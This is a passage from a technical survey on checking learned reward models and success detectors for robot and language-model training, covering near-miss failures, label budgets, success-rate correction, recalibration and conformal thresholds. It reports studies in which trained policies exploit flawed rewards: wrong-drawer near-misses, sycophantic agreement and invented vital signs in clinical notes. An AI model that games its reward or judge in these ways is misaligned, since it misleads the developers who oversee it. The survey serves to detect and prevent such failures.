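| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | +9.2 |
| Drawer, Robometer, objects put back | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 0.0 |
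| Cubes, decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | +68.8 |
| Cubes, decoy first | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 0.0 |
| Cubes, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 0.0 |
| Cubes, decoy second, objects put back | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 0.0 |

All nine predictions were correct. Luo and colleagues made seven of them before training, all except those in the first two rows. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video if there is no simulator. A single training run took 5,040.

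The check predicts the direction of the change but not its size. The gap in scores was only 0.07 with Robometer's published recipe and 0.36 with the second initial policy, but the published recipe produced the larger increase. Even so, the gap was more informative than AUROC. In the restricted drawer experiments with Robometer, the change in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap and 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures.

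The evidence is fairly narrow because the nine studies cover only two simulated tasks and eight of them use some form of Robometer. Before training, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59 on videos of the real robot, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have given a warning there too. But Luo and colleagues trained their policies only in simulation, not on the real robot.

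The developers also had to specify the type of failure in advance. To check attempts that stop just short, they could choose a range, such as opening the right drawer by 40 to 54 mm, and make the same comparison. For a coding agent, they could use patches that fail only one test. The reasoning behind the check doesn't depend on the type of failure, but neither version has been tested in a comparable experiment.

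### Look for failures the initial policy rarely makes

A check on the initial policy can miss a rare failure. If 1% of attempts fail in a particular way, a sample of 120 attempts has a 30% chance of containing none of those failures. Training could still make that failure common if the reward model scores it highly.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) examines which outputs developers should label to find such errors. In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer. The model agreed with the user 3.1% of the time, but the judge rewarded agreement. Optimising the model against that judge would have raised its error rate to 37.7%.

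They then corrected the judge's score for every answer they had labeled. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the initial model, the error rate after optimisation was still above 33%, because nearly all those answers were correct and did not expose the judge's mistake. Their method, envelope sampling, starts from the outputs of a model already optimised against the flawed judge and gives extra weight to the rarer ones. With 256 labels on answers drawn this way, the error rate was 2.1%. Envelope sampling needed about 450 draws to find every answer that mattered, compared with more than 14,000 from the initial model.

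In a second experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues actually trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded documented vital signs, including invented ones. They revised the judge's instructions using eight labeled notes. When those notes came from the initial model, 19.8% of the trained model's notes contained at least three invented vital signs. The figure was 1.0% when envelope sampling supplied the eight notes, slightly below the untrained model's 1.6%. Another language model supplied the reference labels because physicians couldn't practically review thousands of notes.

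A robotics team could adapt this by briefly training a policy against the reward model, labeling the highest-scoring attempts, and then discarding the policy. This would probably reveal failures that the initial policy almost never makes, though that expectation is extrapolated from language models. On a physical robot, the trial itself could cause damage.

### How many labels are enough?

Suppose a developer labels 60 randomly chosen attempts that a success detector accepted, and all 60 are real successes. The true share of false acceptances could still be above zero. If it were $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ attempts would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

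$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 60 attempts, the bound is 4.9%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 attempts. If one of the 60 is false, the bound rises to about 7.7%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and come from the same policy as those the developer cares about. Sixty recordings of one easy scene are weak evidence about a harder one. Wan and colleagues point out that published agreement rates for robot judges usually lack an interval, even though some are based on only about a hundred clips.

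Comparing two stages of training takes more labels. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures rose from 14% to 25% of attempts. With 60 labeled attempts before training and 60 after, that difference is about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 512 at each stage, the same difference is about 4.5 standard errors.

### Correct the success rate for the detector's errors

A detector's acceptance rate isn't the policy's success rate, because the detector misses some successes and accepts some failures. If a developer knows both error rates, the formula given earlier for the expected reward can be solved for the success rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the result in this form:

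$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{accepted rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

It is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. Take the earlier detector that accepts 90% of successes and 11.5% of failures. If it accepts 35% of a policy's attempts, the estimated success rate is

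$$\frac{0.35 - 0.115}{0.90 - 0.115} \approx 0.30.$$

The error rates are estimated from a labeled sample, so the confidence interval around the result has to include their uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives such an interval and a method for dividing the labels between successes and failures to make it narrower.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a weak detector makes the correction unreliable, because any error in the accepted rate is divided by TPR − FPR, which equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. The best model that Navasardyan and colleagues tested had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, so the divisor is 0.54 and errors nearly double. On contact-rich assembly, no model scored above 0.60, so the divisor is at most 0.20 and an error of 3 percentage points in the accepted rate becomes at least 15 percentage points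 after correction.

The correction also fails if the policy starts to make different mistakes. The detector in the example accepts 70% of near-misses, but its overall false positive rate was 11.5% because near-misses were rare in the test data. Suppose that training produces a policy that always ends in a near-miss. The detector now accepts 70% of its attempts, and the formula gives

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.115}{0.785} \approx 0.75.$$

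The true success rate is 0. Both numbers in the denominator are out of date, so no amount of extra scoring by the detector would reveal the problem.

A safer method is to label some attempts by the current policy and use the detector only to make the estimate more precise. *Bias and Uncertainty* describes one version, called PPI++:

$$\text{success rate} = \text{labeled success rate} + \lambda\,(\text{accepted rate overall} - \text{accepted rate in the labeled sample}).$$

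Suppose 20% of a labeled sample succeeded. The detector accepts 30% of that sample but 35% of all attempts, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average. The method chooses $\lambda$ to reduce random error. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, the estimated success rate rises to 20% + 0.8 × (35% − 30%) = 24%.

### Keep a true check out of the reward

Training can be monitored continuously when the true check is easy to run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using a larger model's estimate of whether each answer was correct as the reward. Software also compared all 25,600 answers with the answer key, but the results did not affect training.

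The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true success rate for all 100 training steps, so the policy didn't appear to be exploiting the reward. The reward's expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more ordinary judge built on the same underlying model. On a standard test, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained on the answer key.

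Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained only on problems that the initial model mostly failed. The average score on these problems was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. They had calibrated the reward model on answers of mixed difficulty, and that calibration didn't carry over to problems where most answers were wrong. The share of wrong answers that the reward model accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout training, so the gap wasn't a sign of reward hacking. A gap that exists from the start usually calls for recalibration, while a gap that grows suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the reward. This evidence comes from one small policy and one run per reward, all on mathematics.

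For a robot, the true check may be a person who watches a sample of videos. A coding team could keep some tests out of the reward, preferably ones that cover cases the training tests miss.

### Which attempts to label, and what to plot

Most labels should go to attempts with high scores, because training pushes the policy towards them. Errors can also be concentrated among these attempts. In Luo and colleagues' data, wrong-drawer failures were 17% of nearly 21,000 drawer attempts from different stages of training, but they made up 156 of the 256 attempts with the highest Robometer scores, and 13 of the top 16.

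The developer should still label some low-scoring attempts, or they will never see the successful ones that the reward model scores too low. On Agnihotri and Kapoor's hard problems, only 65% of correct answers scored above 0.5.

Uneven sampling has to be corrected when estimating the success rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attempts score above 0.8. A developer labels 40 of these, of which 24 succeeded, and 20 of the other 900, of which one succeeded. The raw success rate is 25/60, or 42%. Weighting each group by its real share gives a very different answer:

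$$0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 10.5\%.$$

The reliability diagram can be redrawn from the same labels at each checkpoint, a saved stage of training. Training changes the policy, so a diagram from before training becomes out of date. Shum and colleagues, for example, compared their two early reward models using diagrams from a fixed coding agent, not from successive checkpoints of a policy in training.

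Developers should also plot the average score and the true success rate over time. A success probability should match the success rate, but a progress score needn't, so for progress scores developers should watch for changes in the gap between the two. A serious problem may barely change this gap. In the drawer task, training on Robometer raised its average score from 0.32 to about 0.46 and the success rate from 17% to 27%. The gap grew only from about 0.15 to 0.18, while wrong-drawer failures nearly doubled. The plot should therefore include a separate line for each type of near-miss.

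Wan and colleagues propose an additional test that needs no human labels. At each checkpoint, a panel of other reward models checks the attempts that the training reward accepted, and the developer records the share that the panel rejects. A rising share would suggest that the policy has learned to get high scores from one model instead of doing the task. The survey proposes this as a protocol to try and reports no results for it on robots. The panel may also make the same mistakes as the training model. Robometer and RoboReward-8B both scored wrong-drawer failures well above the average attempt, so neither would be a reliable check on the other.

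If near-misses keep rising, pausing to change the reward is more promising than continuing with weaker training, because Luo and colleagues found that weaker training only slowed the rise. No experiment has yet established how large a rise should trigger a pause.

### Recalibrate the scores

If the scores are too high or too low but in the right order, a developer can correct them with a small number of labels. Temperature scaling changes how extreme they are:

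$$s' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. This can't correct a model whose scores are all too high, because it moves low scores up as it moves high scores down. Platt scaling, which Agnihotri and Kapoor used, adds a constant that shifts every score in the same direction.

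Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces scores with observed completion rates, adjusted so that a higher score never gets a lower rate. Suppose four equally large groups score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and their completion rates are 5%, 30%, 20% and 60%. The middle two rates are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the new scores are 0.05, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.60.

In principle, isotonic regression could fix the earlier example, in which a policy that always narrowly failed earned 0.8 and beat one that succeeded half the time. If successes score 1 and attempts that score 0.8 never succeed, the regression changes 0.8 to 0. But this also removes the partial credit, so the policy would again learn nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

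Recalibration of this kind can't repair a wrong ranking. If 50 near-misses score 0.8 and 50 successes score 0.7, isotonic regression gives all of them 0.5. The scores are then perfectly calibrated on those attempts but no longer separate successes from failures. Temperature and Platt scaling would still score the near-misses higher.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's model for scoring code has this limit. When it scored a program above 0.9, the program was correct only 74% of the time. Refitting the scores with 100 labeled programs lowered the expected calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. But the model reads code without running it, so it may miss an unusual input that makes a program fail, and lowering the scores doesn't identify the programs that fail this way.

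Calibrating scores for unfinished work is harder. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2025) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. A leading model greatly overestimated one policy's chance of solving hard competition problems, with a calibration error of 0.51. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression typically failed on these problems because the model didn't overestimate every answer by the same amount. Park and colleagues retrained the model's output layer to predict a range for the probability of success, which reduced the error to 0.07. Since this retraining uses information about the problem and not just the old score, it can also change the ranking.

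The method in *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) generally reduced calibration error, except where the original model was already well calibrated. The method in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) did better than temperature scaling, isotonic regression and Park and colleagues' approach on every benchmark tested. But better estimates on a benchmark don't guarantee better training. Park and colleagues used their estimates to decide how many answers to sample, not as a reward.

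Some developers of language-model agents already recalibrate partial credit. *SCRIBE* (2026) replaces a judge's score for each subgoal with one based on how often attempts with that score completed the whole task. *Terminal-RSI* (2026) adjusts the credit separately for each family of command-line tasks. If at least 20 failures in a family average 0.60 or more, it halves the reward. In a later set of attempts, failures still received 50.09% of all the reward. That share is worth tracking in any training run with partial credit.

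### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction sets a detector's threshold so that its error rate stays within a chosen limit. Suppose a developer has 99 failed attempts and wants to accept at most 5% of failures. The developer orders their scores from lowest to highest and accepts only attempts that score above the 95th. A new failure from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of accepting it is at most 5%. This limit holds even for a poor detector, but a poor detector would also reject most successes.

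Robot failure detectors usually set their threshold from successful attempts rather than failed ones, as in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). This limits how often the detector raises a false alarm and requires no recorded failures, but it does not limit how many failures the detector misses.

The guarantee holds only while new attempts resemble the old ones. Suppose 10% of the original failures were near-misses, and the threshold accepts 45% of near-misses and about 0.6% of other failures. Overall, it accepts about 5% of failures, which meets the limit. If training turns every failure into a near-miss, the same threshold accepts 45% of failures. Wan and colleagues note that selecting attempts by their scores is enough to break the guarantee, since the selected attempts no longer come from the same pool.

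New data can differ from the calibration data even without training. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operators' behaviour all cause this.

To prepare a failure detector for such changes, *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added attempts with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. On a real robot, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of failures detected, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. Flagging every attempt as a failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, so the improved detector beat that baseline only for the second policy. Both policies were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the thresholds would still work as a policy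 changes during training.

When the policy is changing, the developer can reset the threshold at intervals. *C-GRPO* (2026) bounds how far the threshold can drift out of date, and this bound grows with the square root of the number of steps between resets. Waiting four times as long between resets cuts the labeling work to a quarter but doubles the bound. The bound assumes that the policy changes smoothly and that training penalises it for moving away from its starting point.

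*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) presents a method designed to limit the error rate among accepted answers at every point in training, even as the policy changes. The method updates its threshold in every round using a verdict from a reliable checker. This is practical for mathematics answers, but if a robot's attempts need human inspection, a person would have to keep supplying the verdicts that the learned reward was meant to replace.
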